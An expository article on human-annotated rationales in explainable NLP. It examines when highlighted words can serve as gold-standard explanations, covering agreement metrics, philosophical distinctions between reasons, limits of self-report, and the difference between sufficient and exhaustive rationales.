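# Human-annotated rationales as gold standards in explainable NLP: when they can be treated as exhaustive reasons

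## Human rationales and the argument for using them as a gold standard

Explainable natural language processing (NLP) is the study of why a language-processing model gives the output it does. Much of its data comes from human annotators, who label a text and mark the words that support the label. The marked words are called a rationale, or highlight, and researchers compare them with the words that a model's explanation picks out. A rationale serves as a gold standard when researchers treat it as the correct answer and count any departure from it as an error.

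*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives the example of a short film review labeled negative: "this film is extraordinarily horrendous and I'm not going to waste any more words ...". The words "extraordinarily horrendous" are marked as the rationale. Someone who saw only those two words would still call the review negative, so the rationale is sufficient, meaning that it supports the label without the rest of the text.

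Annotators of rationales can only mark text that is already in the input, at the granularity of words, phrases, sentences or whole paragraphs. This suits film reviews better than it suits other tasks. In another of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, one sentence has a race dog running on a track, a second has it running around a yard, and the label is that the two contradict each other. An annotator can mark words in both sentences, but neither contains the fact that connects them, which is that people do not usually have race tracks in their yards. A free-text explanation, which the annotator writes in their own words, can include that fact. Structured explanations lie between rationales and free text. They are also written, but the annotator has to follow rules, which may require reusing certain phrases from the input or building a chain of separate facts that leads to the answer. In WorldTree,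 a collection of elementary-school science questions, the chains average 6.3 facts.

Gold standards are easiest to apply to rationales because a program can compare two sets of marked words one by one. Explanations written as sentences are harder to compare, since two of them may express the same reason with hardly a word in common.

### From hint to answer key

Rationales entered NLP as a way to save annotators' labour. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train a classifier of film reviews on fewer examples. A review has hundreds of words but only a one-bit label, so a learning algorithm needs many reviews to identify which words were responsible for the label. Annotators already have a fair idea after reading the review, so they were asked to highlight a few telling passages, such as "the romance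 was enchanting". For three of the four annotators timed, this took roughly twice as long as labelling alone.

One of the three researchers marked passages in 1,800 reviews, between eight and nine per review on average. For each marked passage, they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, here a classifier that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights, with the added constraint that it be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review x and its copy v, the constraint is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where w holds the word weights and μ is the minimum gap. Training penalized violations of the constraint but still allowed them. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 unseen ones rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

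These rationales were hints. The guidelines did not ask for every reason, and Zaidan and colleagues saw annotation as a noisy process that reflects the annotator's decision "imperfectly and incompletely".

Nine years later, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used human annotations to test a model's rationales but not to train the model. Their model combined a generator that picks words out of a text with an encoder that predicts the rating from those words alone. They trained the two together, with penalties for picking many words or scattered ones. On beer reviews, they checked whether the words picked to explain the rating for appearance lay in sentences that annotators had labelled as being about appearance. For their best model, 96.3% did, against 80.6% for a model based on attention weights and 38.3% for a support vector machine. However, the labels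 recorded what a sentence was about, not whether it justified the rating. Lei and colleagues conceded that what counts as a rationale can be ambiguous, and chose tasks where they thought the ambiguity was small.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made human rationales a standing answer key by gathering seven datasets that contain them into one benchmark. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind this approach, then questions it. The approach treats a rationale as another kind of label, which annotators supply alongside the label for the document. NLP already relies on people's judgment of whether a review is negative, so it seems natural to rely on their judgment of why.

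Researchers still use human rationales as a gold standard. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for how plausible an explanation is. However, humans no longer always produce the gold rationales themselves. For two of the datasets in *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model produced the rationales and two people then checked a subset, 195 examples in one dataset and 51 in the other.

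Wiegreffe and Marasović list three current uses of the same marks: giving a model extra training signal for its main task, as in Zaidan's experiment; training a model to produce explanations of its own predictions; and scoring the explanations that models produce.

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people regard as good reasons for the label, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that an explanation can have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human explanations may be convincing with no guarantee of faithfulness. Agreement with human rationales is evidence of plausibility, but DeYoung and colleagues state explicitly that it does not establish what the model relied on.

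### Measuring agreement

Suppose a review labeled negative contains the sentence "The acting is fine but the story is painfully dull". An annotator marks the last five words, "the story is painfully dull". A model's explanation consists of "but", "painfully" and "dull", the last two of which the annotator also marked.

A token is the unit into which a program splits text, roughly a word. Token precision is the share of the model's tokens that the annotator also marked, here 2/3, or 0.67. Token recall is the share of the annotator's tokens that the model also marked, here 2/5, or 0.4. F1 is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), here 0.5, so it is low if either one is low.

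Intersection over union, which DeYoung and colleagues borrowed from computer vision, compares whole passages by dividing the number of words two passages share by the number they cover between them. "Painfully dull" shares two words with the annotator's passage, and together they cover five, which gives 0.4. DeYoung and colleagues count a passage as a match only above 0.5, so this one fails. The lone "but" also fails, so the F1 score for matched passages is zero. If the model had also picked "is", the overlap would have been 3/5 and the passage would have matched. One of the model's two passages would then be right and the annotator's only passage found, which would raise the F1 score to 0.67.

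Many explanation methods give each word an importance score rather than selecting or rejecting it. DeYoung and colleagues evaluate these methods by varying the cut-off score, computing precision and recall at each cut-off, and taking the area under the resulting curve.

A version of Lei's model reached a token F1 of 0.69 on e-SNLI when trained on human rationales, compared with 0.38 when trained without them. The same training did not produce a similar gain on film reviews, where the model scored 0.29 with rationales and 0.32 without.

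Cohen's kappa usually measures agreement between two people, correcting for the agreement they would reach by marking at random. If a second annotator marks the three words that the model picked, the two annotators agree on six of the ten words. They both mark two and both leave four ("The acting is fine"). The first annotator marks half of the words and the second marks three tenths, so by chance both would mark a given word 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3) and both would leave it 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7), for an expected agreement of 50%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

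Correcting for chance agreement matters most when rationales are short. In the film reviews that Carton and colleagues analysed, the rationales cover about 11% of the text. Two people who each marked 11% of a review at random would agree on about 80% of its words, so raw agreement of 80% on these reviews would be no better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 on six of their datasets.

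### The argument in five premises

All the scores that compare a model with an annotator take the annotator's marks as correct. The case for doing so runs as follows:

1. The marks are reasons for the label.
2. They are all the reasons for the label.
3. Another competent annotator, fairly asked, would mark the same words.
4. The model can fairly be held to those marks.
5. All this still holds when someone reuses the marks on another dataset or task.

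The argument's conclusion is that a model's explanation is good to the extent that it matches the annotators' marks, and wrong wherever it differs from them.

Premise 1 requires everything the annotator marked to support the label, while Premise 2 requires the rationale to be exhaustive, meaning that it marks all the evidence for the label. If the annotator marks only "extraordinarily horrendous" in the film review, the rationale meets the first premise but not the second, because the reviewer's refusal to waste more words is also evidence that the review is negative. Wiegreffe and Marasović also give an exhaustive version, which marks "waste any more words on it" as well.

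The marks can serve as a standard only if premise 3 holds. Otherwise, a low score may show only that the model's output differs from one person's marking habits. The premise includes the words "fairly asked" because two annotators with different instructions can mark different amounts of text without disagreeing.

The first three premises concern people and texts, and only the fourth concerns a model. How strong the fourth premise must be depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to measure plausibility, the premise need only be that an explanation addressed to people should give reasons they recognise. If someone reads the score as evidence of how the model reached its answer, the premise must be much stronger, because a model could correctly label the review "negative" by relying on the word "waste".

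Premise 5 is easy to overlook because reusing annotations is so common. For example, the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC comes with marked sentences that now serve as rationales. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the dataset's creators originally collected them to check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer.

Not every use needs all five. Zaidan and colleagues needed very little beyond a loose form of the first. The extra constraint they put on the classifier applies only to marked passages, so if an annotator skipped a reason, the classifier could still learn it from the labels. Their results are consistent with this. With 1,600 training reviews and rationales on only half of them, accuracy was 91.7%, close to the 92.2% they got with rationales on all. They also dropped rationales at random from every review, to imitate a lazy annotator, and the results hardly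 changed. The method didn't depend on a second annotator's agreement either. All the training rationales came from one person, and the test was whether the classifier labelled new reviews correctly, so bad rationales would have lowered its accuracy.

Other training methods depend more on the marks. A model trained to reproduce them exactly learns that unmarked words are not evidence. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) call learning from rationales "elusive in practice" and find that predicting the marks as accurately as possible is not necessarily the best way to improve a model's accuracy on the task itself. Their strategies that took this into account gained 3% on MultiRC. A model that learns to explain from human marks will tend to leave out the same evidence its annotators did, which misleads users only if they read a highlight as the full account rather than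 as one good reason.

Researchers who score explanations against human marks have no separate test for faults in those marks. If an explanation picks all eight words in the exhaustive version of the film review and is scored against the two-word rationale, its precision is only 2/8, or 0.25, because it is more complete than the annotator's rationale. Its recall is 1, but an explanation that picked just "extraordinarily horrendous" would also have a recall of 1, despite missing the reviewer's second reason. Recall can show that an explanation is complete only if the marks are complete. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat recall as a direct measure of completeness on datasets with exhaustive marks, and as a noisy one elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that incomplete human marks cannot be used to automatically score the plausibility of a method designed to pick out all the evidence,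 because the two sets differ by design.

Using the same human rationales to rank two explanation methods is somewhat safer, as long as missing annotations lower both methods' scores about equally. They probably will not if one method selects many more words than the other, because that method has more chances to select a good reason that no annotator marked.

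## Are the marked words reasons for the label?

Suppose an annotator labels a film review negative and marks the words "painfully dull". Those words could be a reason for the label in three senses. They could support it, giving any reader grounds for calling the review negative. They could have led this annotator to choose it. Or they could explain how the label follows from the text. Words can support a label without having led anyone to choose it or explaining how it follows, so the premise that annotators mark reasons is much safer if it means only that the marked words support the label.

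### Supporting a label and causing it

Philosophers make similar distinctions about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes three kinds of reason. A normative, or justifying, reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration the person acts on. An explanatory reason explains why the person acted.

If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that is a justifying reason for a finance minister to introduce one, and it may also be the minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax still has a good justification, which played no part in her decision.

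Motivating and explanatory reasons differ when someone is mistaken. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, although it never happened. The fact that he believes it happened explains the killing, which nothing justifies.

*All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes* (McHugh and Way, 2022) applies the distinction between normative and motivating reasons to beliefs as well as actions, which makes it more relevant to labelling. An annotator might decide that a review is negative on reading its first line, "I want my money back", but mark "painfully dull" further down when asked for a rationale. The marked words would then justify the label without having motivated it. Another annotator might read "I laughed from start to finish" in a review of a horror film, mistake the film for a comedy, and label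 the review positive. If that annotator honestly marked the sentence that prompted the label, it would not justify the label.

Researchers have asked annotators both for reasons that justify a label and for the reasons that led them to choose it. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) reprints the instructions from many datasets. Annotators for FEVER, a collection of claims to be checked against Wikipedia, were asked about justification. They had to consider whether the sentences they selected would by themselves give them "strong reason to believe" that a claim was true. In a study of web search, annotators judged whether a page was relevant to a query and pasted in text that supported their decision. They were also asked partly about motivation, because they had to write that the text had not helped if images had led them to their decision instead.

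The marked words only have to justify the label if they are used to score the plausibility of a model's explanations. If they are used as a record of how people reason, they also have to be the annotators' motivating reasons.

### Evidence, mechanism and procedure

A justifying or motivating reason doesn't have to show how the label follows from the text. Tan separates explanations that show this from those that don't, and sorts the human explanations in NLP datasets into evidence, proximal mechanisms and procedures.

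Rationales are evidence for a label. In Tan's example from FEVER, the claim is that 1997 was the year *No Way Out* was released. One Wikipedia sentence introduces *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut album, and the next begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". An annotator who marks both sentences has supplied evidence for the claim. A proximal mechanism adds the steps that connect this evidence to the claim: "It" refers to *No Way Out*, and the date is its release date, so the album came out in 1997. The mechanism is "proximal" because it covers only the nearest steps, as everyday explanations generally do.

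A procedure is a set of steps that someone else can follow to get the label. In Tan's example, the task is to decide whether the two people named in "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen were spotted in New York City" are married. The procedure is to check whether the words "and his wife" come between the two names. A programmer could easily turn this into a rule, which would be much harder with the explanation about the album. But someone can follow a procedure without understanding how it works. The marriage rule gives the right answer for Brady and Bündchen, but it would also wrongly label Alan Reed and Carla Gomez as married in "Alan Reed and his wife met Carla Gomez".

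Tan concludes that "evidence alone does not explain", because marked words do not show how they lead to the label. He finds no counterpart to such evidence among psychologists' definitions of explanation, and suggests calling the marked words evidence or a rationale rather than an explanation.

Some marked words leave the reader more to add than others. Anyone who knows English can get from "extraordinarily horrendous" to a negative label. In the album example the reader has to work out what "It" refers to, and in the race-dog example the reader needs a fact that is in neither sentence. The more the reader has to add, the less a match between two sets of marks shows about whether the reasoning behind them was the same. A program that looked for sentences containing "No Way Out" or "1997" would pick both of the annotator's sentences about the album and score perfectly without connecting "It"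 to anything.

Asking annotators to write out the mechanism doesn't guarantee they will provide one. Tan gives two examples from e-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators explain how a first sentence, the premise, bears on a second, the hypothesis. In one, the premise describes men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The annotator's explanation, "The men are attending the festival", repeats the hypothesis. In the other, both sentences place some bikers on a stone road, and the annotator wrote that the presence of spectators implied a bike competition. Marking "on a stone road" in both sentences would have been a better justification. Tan's objection therefore limits what researchers can use a rationale to show, but marked words can still be good evidence. Tan accepts that evidence may be useful for training models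 and as a reference answer.

### Can annotators report what moved them?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot identify what influenced their own judgments. In an experiment similar to rationale annotation, they gave 152 psychology students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read the full excerpt, while others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. All of them rated the excerpt's emotional impact, then considered how each passage had affected that impact, or would have if included.

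Leaving out a passage made no detectable difference to the ratings. For each passage, the average ratings with and without it differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the passage about the crib said it had increased the impact. If they had been annotators marking reasons for their ratings, most would presumably have marked that passage, and their agreement would have made it look like a reliable gold rationale.

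People also overlook things that do influence them. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for the cause of a judgment work out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would, rather than recalling the cause from memory. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long job application and varied five details in it, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their judgments. A separate group saw no application and guessed how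 such details would affect their judgments.

The readers' reports closely resembled the outsiders' guesses, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports were also accurate, correlating at 0.94 with the details' actual effects, but the outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports were largely inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic they expected her to be, and 0.11 for how flexible.

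These results do not show how often annotators' marks are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes, and they concede that the students who read Updike may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Critics later objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-application data found evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to be accurate where their culture clearly specifies what should lead to what, as with judgments of intelligence. Deciding that "painfully dull" makes a review negative seems closer to judging intelligence than to deciding how much one likes a stranger.

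Wilson and Keil describe a different problem in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* (1998): people can often predict things they cannot explain. Most drivers know that their car will start when they turn the key, but few could say in any detail why. If asked, they would say something about the ignition being connected to the battery and the engine, which explains very little. Tan applies this to annotation, where someone who labels texts correctly may be unable to explain the labels well. Marking words is easier than explaining an engine, but a reader who correctly senses that a review is sarcastic may still mark the wrong words as the source of the sarcasm.

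The best reply to the evidence against self-report is that a justification can be good even if it did not cause the judgment. "Painfully dull" supports a negative label whether or not the annotator had already made up their mind, and other people can check this just by reading the words. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people name plausible causes, the case for using marks to score plausibility is stronger, because the marks then record what people generally regard as good grounds. The passage about the crib reasonably explains what is distressing in the excerpt, but it is a poor explanation of what raised the students' ratings.

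If we accept this reply, we can't also use the marks as a record of human reasoning. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. Each stated reason might be a good reason to admit someone, but a dataset of such reasons would still misrepresent how people made the decisions.

### Explaining someone else's label

Annotators sometimes have to justify a label they did not choose. In CoS-E, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about common sense, workers were given the correct answer and asked why it was the most appropriate one. They were also told to highlight words in the question that justified it, and they could not continue until they had marked something. Their marks are not reliable evidence of how anyone reached the answer, because the workers did not have to reach it themselves.

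The marks may still justify the answer even if the annotator doesn't believe it, but only if there is a good case for that answer. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, researchers who collect explanations after the label is given assume that the annotator finds the label correct or at least likely. Studies have found this assumption wrong in several tasks, including natural language inference (the task in e-SNLI) and relation extraction (identifying how the people or things in a sentence are related). Wiegreffe and Marasović write that when annotators are unsure of the label, their explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

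A reluctant guess looks the same in the finished dataset as a confident rationale. Tan notes that people can explain even incorrect labels, and treats this as a reason to be sceptical of using explanations as ground truth. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person where possible, and otherwise asking the annotator whether they agree with the label. Either method will mean discarding some data, because the marks of someone who prefers a different label cannot serve as the gold rationale for the official label.

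### Labels that rest on absence

Some labels are correct because of what a text does not contain. For WikiAttack, a dataset of online comments, 40 students highlighted the passages they considered personal attacks. This works for comments that contain an attack. But if the whole comment is "Thanks for fixing the date in the second paragraph", no particular word is a reason for the label "no attack". Marking "Thanks" would not help, since a comment can begin with thanks and end with an insult. Even someone who had seen every word would need to know that the comment contained no others.

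The natural solution is to leave such comments unmarked, but an empty rationale is hard to score. Any word the model picks counts as an error, and if it correctly picks nothing, precision and recall both become zero divided by zero. Suppose 80 of 100 comments contain no attack. If the evaluator counts undefined scores as zero, even a perfect model averages only 0.2. If the evaluator counts two empty sets as a perfect match, a program that never picks a word averages 0.8.

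Forcing annotators to mark something would probably be worse. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that when the absence of something is a cause, people rarely name it and instead point to something irrelevant that did happen. An annotator who has to justify "no attack" with a highlight has the same problem, because the reason for the label is something missing from the text.

Some negative labels do not have this problem, because something in the text is incompatible with the other label. In the web-search study, annotators who judged a page definitely irrelevant were asked for text showing that it had nothing to do with the query. They could often find some. For example, a paragraph about pruning roses is decent evidence that a page will not help with a tax return. Similarly, the sentence that dates *No Way Out* to 1997 refutes the claim that it came out in 1995.

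Neutral sentence pairs in e-SNLI do have the problem. A pair is neutral if the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out. In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis is "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk". The annotator's highlight amounts to "man running on the sidewalk". Someone who saw only these words could not tell whether the premise confirmed them, contradicted them or did neither. The highlight does help a reader who has both sentences, by showing which part of the hypothesis the premise fails to settle. But the reason for the label is that the premise contains nothing about running, and there are no words an annotator could mark to show this.

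Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the e-SNLI highlights for neutral pairs were only a step towards collecting free-text explanations, in which an annotator can write that a man in white shorts need not be running. They advise against using such highlights to develop or evaluate models' explanations.

### Evidence on both sides

Film reviews often contain both praise and criticism, so the label depends on which outweighs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure in reasons for action. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Both remain reasons after the person has decided.

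Rationale annotators usually mark only the words that support the label. In "The acting is fine but the story is painfully dull", an annotator who justifies a negative label leaves "The acting is fine" unmarked, just as they would a neutral summary of the plot. Words that count against the label therefore look the same in the dataset as words that have no bearing on it. If a model picks "fine" along with "painfully" and "dull", perhaps because it weighed the praise against the criticism, its precision is no higher than if it had picked "but" instead of "fine".

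The marked words in a mixed review are still reasons for the label, but they do not explain why that label was preferable to the other one. An annotator given the opposite label could have marked "The acting is fine", which is also a real reason, so a good rationale does not show that the label is right. Some researchers have asked annotators to mark the opposing evidence as well, which makes both sides visible but does not record how much weight each deserves.

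### Labels that people cannot predict

Everything so far assumes that people can tell what the label should be. Tan distinguishes emulation tasks, in which a model learns to make judgments as people do, from discovery tasks, in which the label comes from some process outside human judgment. Predicting how popular a tweet will become is a discovery task, and so is predicting whether a medical treatment will work. A model may find patterns in such data that people do not recognise.

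Most datasets of human explanations concern emulation tasks, where competent readers can usually recognise the right label. They may not be able to in discovery tasks. Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples are detecting deception and predicting whether an offender will reoffend, which people may struggle to explain even after intensive training. An annotator told that a hotel review is fake can easily mark "absolutely amazing" as suspicious. If the same annotator had been told that the review was genuine, those words might have seemed like a happy guest's enthusiasm. The marks would show what people associate with lying, which may have little to do with which reviews are lies.

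This also weakens the defence of marks that did not cause the judgment, which was that other people can check whether the words support the label. When nobody can predict the label well, the people checking are likely to share the annotator's mistaken ideas, so their agreement is weak evidence. A better check would be to tell some annotators the true label and others the false one, and see whether readers find the rationales for the true labels more convincing.

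Whether a task is emulation or discovery depends on the exact question, not just the subject. Researchers have to discover whether a drug works. But in one dataset of clinical-trial articles, experts answered questions about what an article reported and marked the passage that supported their answer. They could do this reliably by reading carefully, even if the trial had reached the wrong conclusion.

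### When a task is suitable for marking

A researcher can test most of these requirements with a small pilot study before collecting a full set of rationales. People who haven't been told the label should be able to predict it from the text at well above chance. The people who mark the words should accept the label, and the researcher can ask them whether they do.

The label should also depend on words in the text, and on only some of them. To test this, the researcher can show new readers only the marked words and ask them for the label. If they do little better than guessing, the marked words do not justify the label. Sometimes readers will fail because connecting the words to the label requires a fact that is not in the text, as with the race dog, and a free-text explanation is then better. When a text has evidence on both sides, annotators need to mark the opposing evidence too if the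 rationale is meant to show why they chose one label over the other.

These checks have to be made separately for each label, because a dataset can contain both suitable and unsuitable labels. In WikiAttack, marked words can justify the label "attack" but not "no attack". In e-SNLI, they can justify many of the entailments and some of the contradictions, but not the neutral pairs. An average score over either dataset would combine examples where annotators could mark a reason with examples where there was none to mark.

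## The difference between sufficient and exhaustive reasons

Readers who see only the marked words can test whether a rationale is sufficient but not whether it is exhaustive, because they never see the reasons the annotator left unmarked.

### Definitions and worked examples

A set of units (words or sentences) from a text is sufficient for a label if a competent reader who saw only those units would give that label. It is minimal sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A rationale is exhaustive if it contains all the evidence for the label.

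Take an invented film review with the label "positive":

1. This is Mara Lind's third film.
2. The script is brilliant.
3. The acting is superb.

Any set that contains sentence 2 or sentence 3 is sufficient. The only minimal sufficient sets are {2} and {3}, and the exhaustive rationale is their union, {2, 3}. An annotator who marks only "The script is brilliant" has therefore given a sufficient rationale that isn't exhaustive.

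Now take the claim that the author of *The Glass Harbour*, an invented novel, was born in Norway. The text is:

1. Ida Holm wrote *The Glass Harbour*.
2. Holm was born in Norway.
3. The novel is 300 pages long.

Sentence 1 gives no birthplace, and sentence 2 does not connect Holm with the book, so an annotator who leaves out either sentence has not justified the label. The only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2}, which is also the exhaustive rationale.

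Suppose the text also has a fourth sentence, "The Norwegian-born author of *The Glass Harbour* lives in Rome". This establishes the claim by itself, so the minimal sufficient sets are now {1, 2} and {4}, and the exhaustive rationale is {1, 2, 4}. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) quotes Mackie's definition of a cause as an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". Sentence 1 now fits this definition because it is not enough alone, {1, 2} fails without it, and sentence 4 establishes the claim without {1, 2}.

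A reason can thus be good without being necessary. If someone looked for reasons in the film review by deleting one sentence at a time, it would stay positive every time, and they would wrongly conclude that neither piece of praise mattered.

Merging the minimal sets into a single rationale also loses the information about which sentences belong together. Scored against {1, 2, 4}, a model that picks only sentence 4 has the same recall (1/3) as a model that picks only sentence 1, even though sentence 4 proves the claim by itself and sentence 1 does not. An evaluator needs a list of the minimal sufficient sets to distinguish the two models.

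### What counts as all the evidence

The difference is easiest to see when a word is repeated. If a review contains "great" twice, either occurrence may be sufficient on its own, but an exhaustive rationale has to include both.

The union of the minimal sufficient sets can miss weak evidence, and whether it does depends on how much evidence the reader needs. Suppose the film review also contains "I stayed to the end", a mild sign that the reviewer liked the film, and that each piece of praise is worth three points and this sentence one. If a reader needs three points to call the review positive, the minimal sufficient sets are still {2} and {3}, so their union leaves out the mild sentence even though it is evidence. If the reader needs four points, the union includes the mild sentence, because it and either piece of praise now form a minimal sufficient set. If the reader needs five, the union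 leaves it out again, because it and one piece of praise add up to only four, while the two pieces of praise are enough without it.

The union of the minimal sufficient sets leaves out any evidence that isn't needed in at least one of them. Researchers who also want weak evidence have to ask annotators to mark anything that favours the label, however slightly. In an enthusiastic review, that could be nearly every sentence.

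Context words raise a similar problem when annotators mark individual words. In a beer review that complains of "no lacing" (lacing is the foam left on the glass), neither word is a complaint without the other, so both belong in the rationale. In "the story is painfully dull", a reader can recognise the criticism from the last two words, but needs "the story" to know what is dull. An annotator who marks the whole clause and one who marks only "painfully dull" have found the same evidence.

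An exhaustive rationale covers only the evidence for the given label. Evidence for the opposite label still matters for sufficiency, because adding it to a sufficient rationale can make the rationale insufficient. For example, "The script is brilliant" is sufficient for a positive label by itself, but not if the next sentence is "Everything else is a disaster".

### How comprehensiveness became a criterion

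Lei and colleagues required a rationale to be short and coherent, and to lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. They did not require it to contain all the evidence, and their penalty for selecting many words discouraged including it all. If "The script is brilliant" already gives the right rating, adding "The acting is superb" increases the penalty by four words' worth and improves the prediction little, if at all.

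Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, added comprehensiveness as a further condition. Let X be the text, Y the label, R the rationale and Rᶜ its complement, the text that remains when the rationale is taken out. Their conditions are:

- Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X). The rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h. The complement leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a fixed amount h.
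- Compactness: the rationale has at most s words and at most c switches between selected and unselected words.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, it is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. If the rationale makes the label certain and the complement leaves both labels equally likely, the difference is 1 bit. If the complement still contains "The acting is superb", the label's entropy given the complement is close to 0 and the condition fails.

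Yu and colleagues require comprehensiveness partly because a rationale should contain all the relevant information, but mainly because the condition prevents a failure they call degeneration. Suppose the program that selects words has already determined the label. It could select the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. A second program could then predict the label perfectly from the position of the selected word, so the rationale would be sufficient and very compact but explain nothing. The real evidence would still be among the unselected words, so the rationale would fail the comprehensiveness condition.

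To enforce the condition, Yu and colleagues trained a second program to predict the label from the words the selector left out, and trained the selector to make that program fail. In one example, a beer review with a negative label for appearance describes the beer as "really cloudy" and "like swamp water". Without the second program, a selector with access to the predicted label chose ". looks", "no" and "no". When trained with the second program, the selector chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

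This is a much better rationale, but it still leaves out "swamp water". The condition only limits how well the complement predicts the label, so a selector can satisfy it without finding every piece of evidence. The conditions can also conflict. If a long review is full of praise, it may be impossible to remove enough of it without exceeding the word limit.

Degeneration gives little reason to require exhaustive rationales from people, because an annotator who is trying to justify a label won't mark a full stop as a code for "positive". Researchers who want exhaustive human marks have to rely on Yu and colleagues' other justification, or on what they want to use the marks for.

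### Measuring comprehensiveness on a model

DeYoung and colleagues turned both ideas into scores for a single prediction. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for text x, and let r be the rationale. The scores are:

- Comprehensiveness score = m(x) − m(x without r)
- Sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means removing the rationale made the model much less confident. A sufficiency score close to zero means the rationale alone kept the model about as confident as the full text did, so lower is better. Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident, which is unexpected if the rationale was the reason for the prediction.

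Three hypothetical models each give the film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The first relies on both pieces of praise. The second has learned that reviews mentioning the director Mara Lind are nearly always positive. The third relies almost entirely on the word "brilliant".

| What the model relies on | Probability without sentence 2 | Probability without sentences 2 and 3 | Comprehensiveness score of {2} | Comprehensiveness score of {2, 3} |
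|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces of praise | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| The director's name | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The word "brilliant" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The human rationale {2, 3} is exhaustive whichever model is tested, yet it scores only 0.05 on the model that relies on the director's name. The partial rationale {2} scores 0.60 on the model that relies on "brilliant", because the evidence it omits hardly affects that model. A reader therefore cannot tell from a comprehensiveness score whether an annotator marked all the evidence.

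The sufficiency score also depends on the model. If the model that relies on the director's name assigns a probability of 0.58 when given only sentences 2 and 3, the sufficiency score is a poor 0.37, even though any person would find those sentences convincing. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales can score badly on both measures even when the model is highly accurate.

For explanation methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues keep the top-scoring words, up to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. If annotators typically marked only one of two reasons, this limit may be too short to include both. Incomplete human marks can therefore distort even a metric that doesn't involve comparing the model's words with the annotator's.

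DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over five cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On film reviews, the average comprehensiveness score was 0.187 for LIME, which estimates each word's importance from the model's predictions on altered versions of the text, and 0.058 for words in random order.

### Is a missing reason an error?

Wiegreffe and Marasović hold that a valid highlight must be sufficient but need not be exhaustive. For example, if "great" appears twice in a review, they consider it a valid justification to mark only one occurrence. They describe exhaustiveness as "a means to quantify faithfulness".

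If a researcher removes only the marked "great", the model may stay just as confident. The comprehensiveness score is the same whether the model ignored the marked word or used it and then relied on the other one once the first was gone. If the researcher removes both and the model is still confident, it can evidently make the prediction without either. Marking both therefore makes a low score much easier to interpret.

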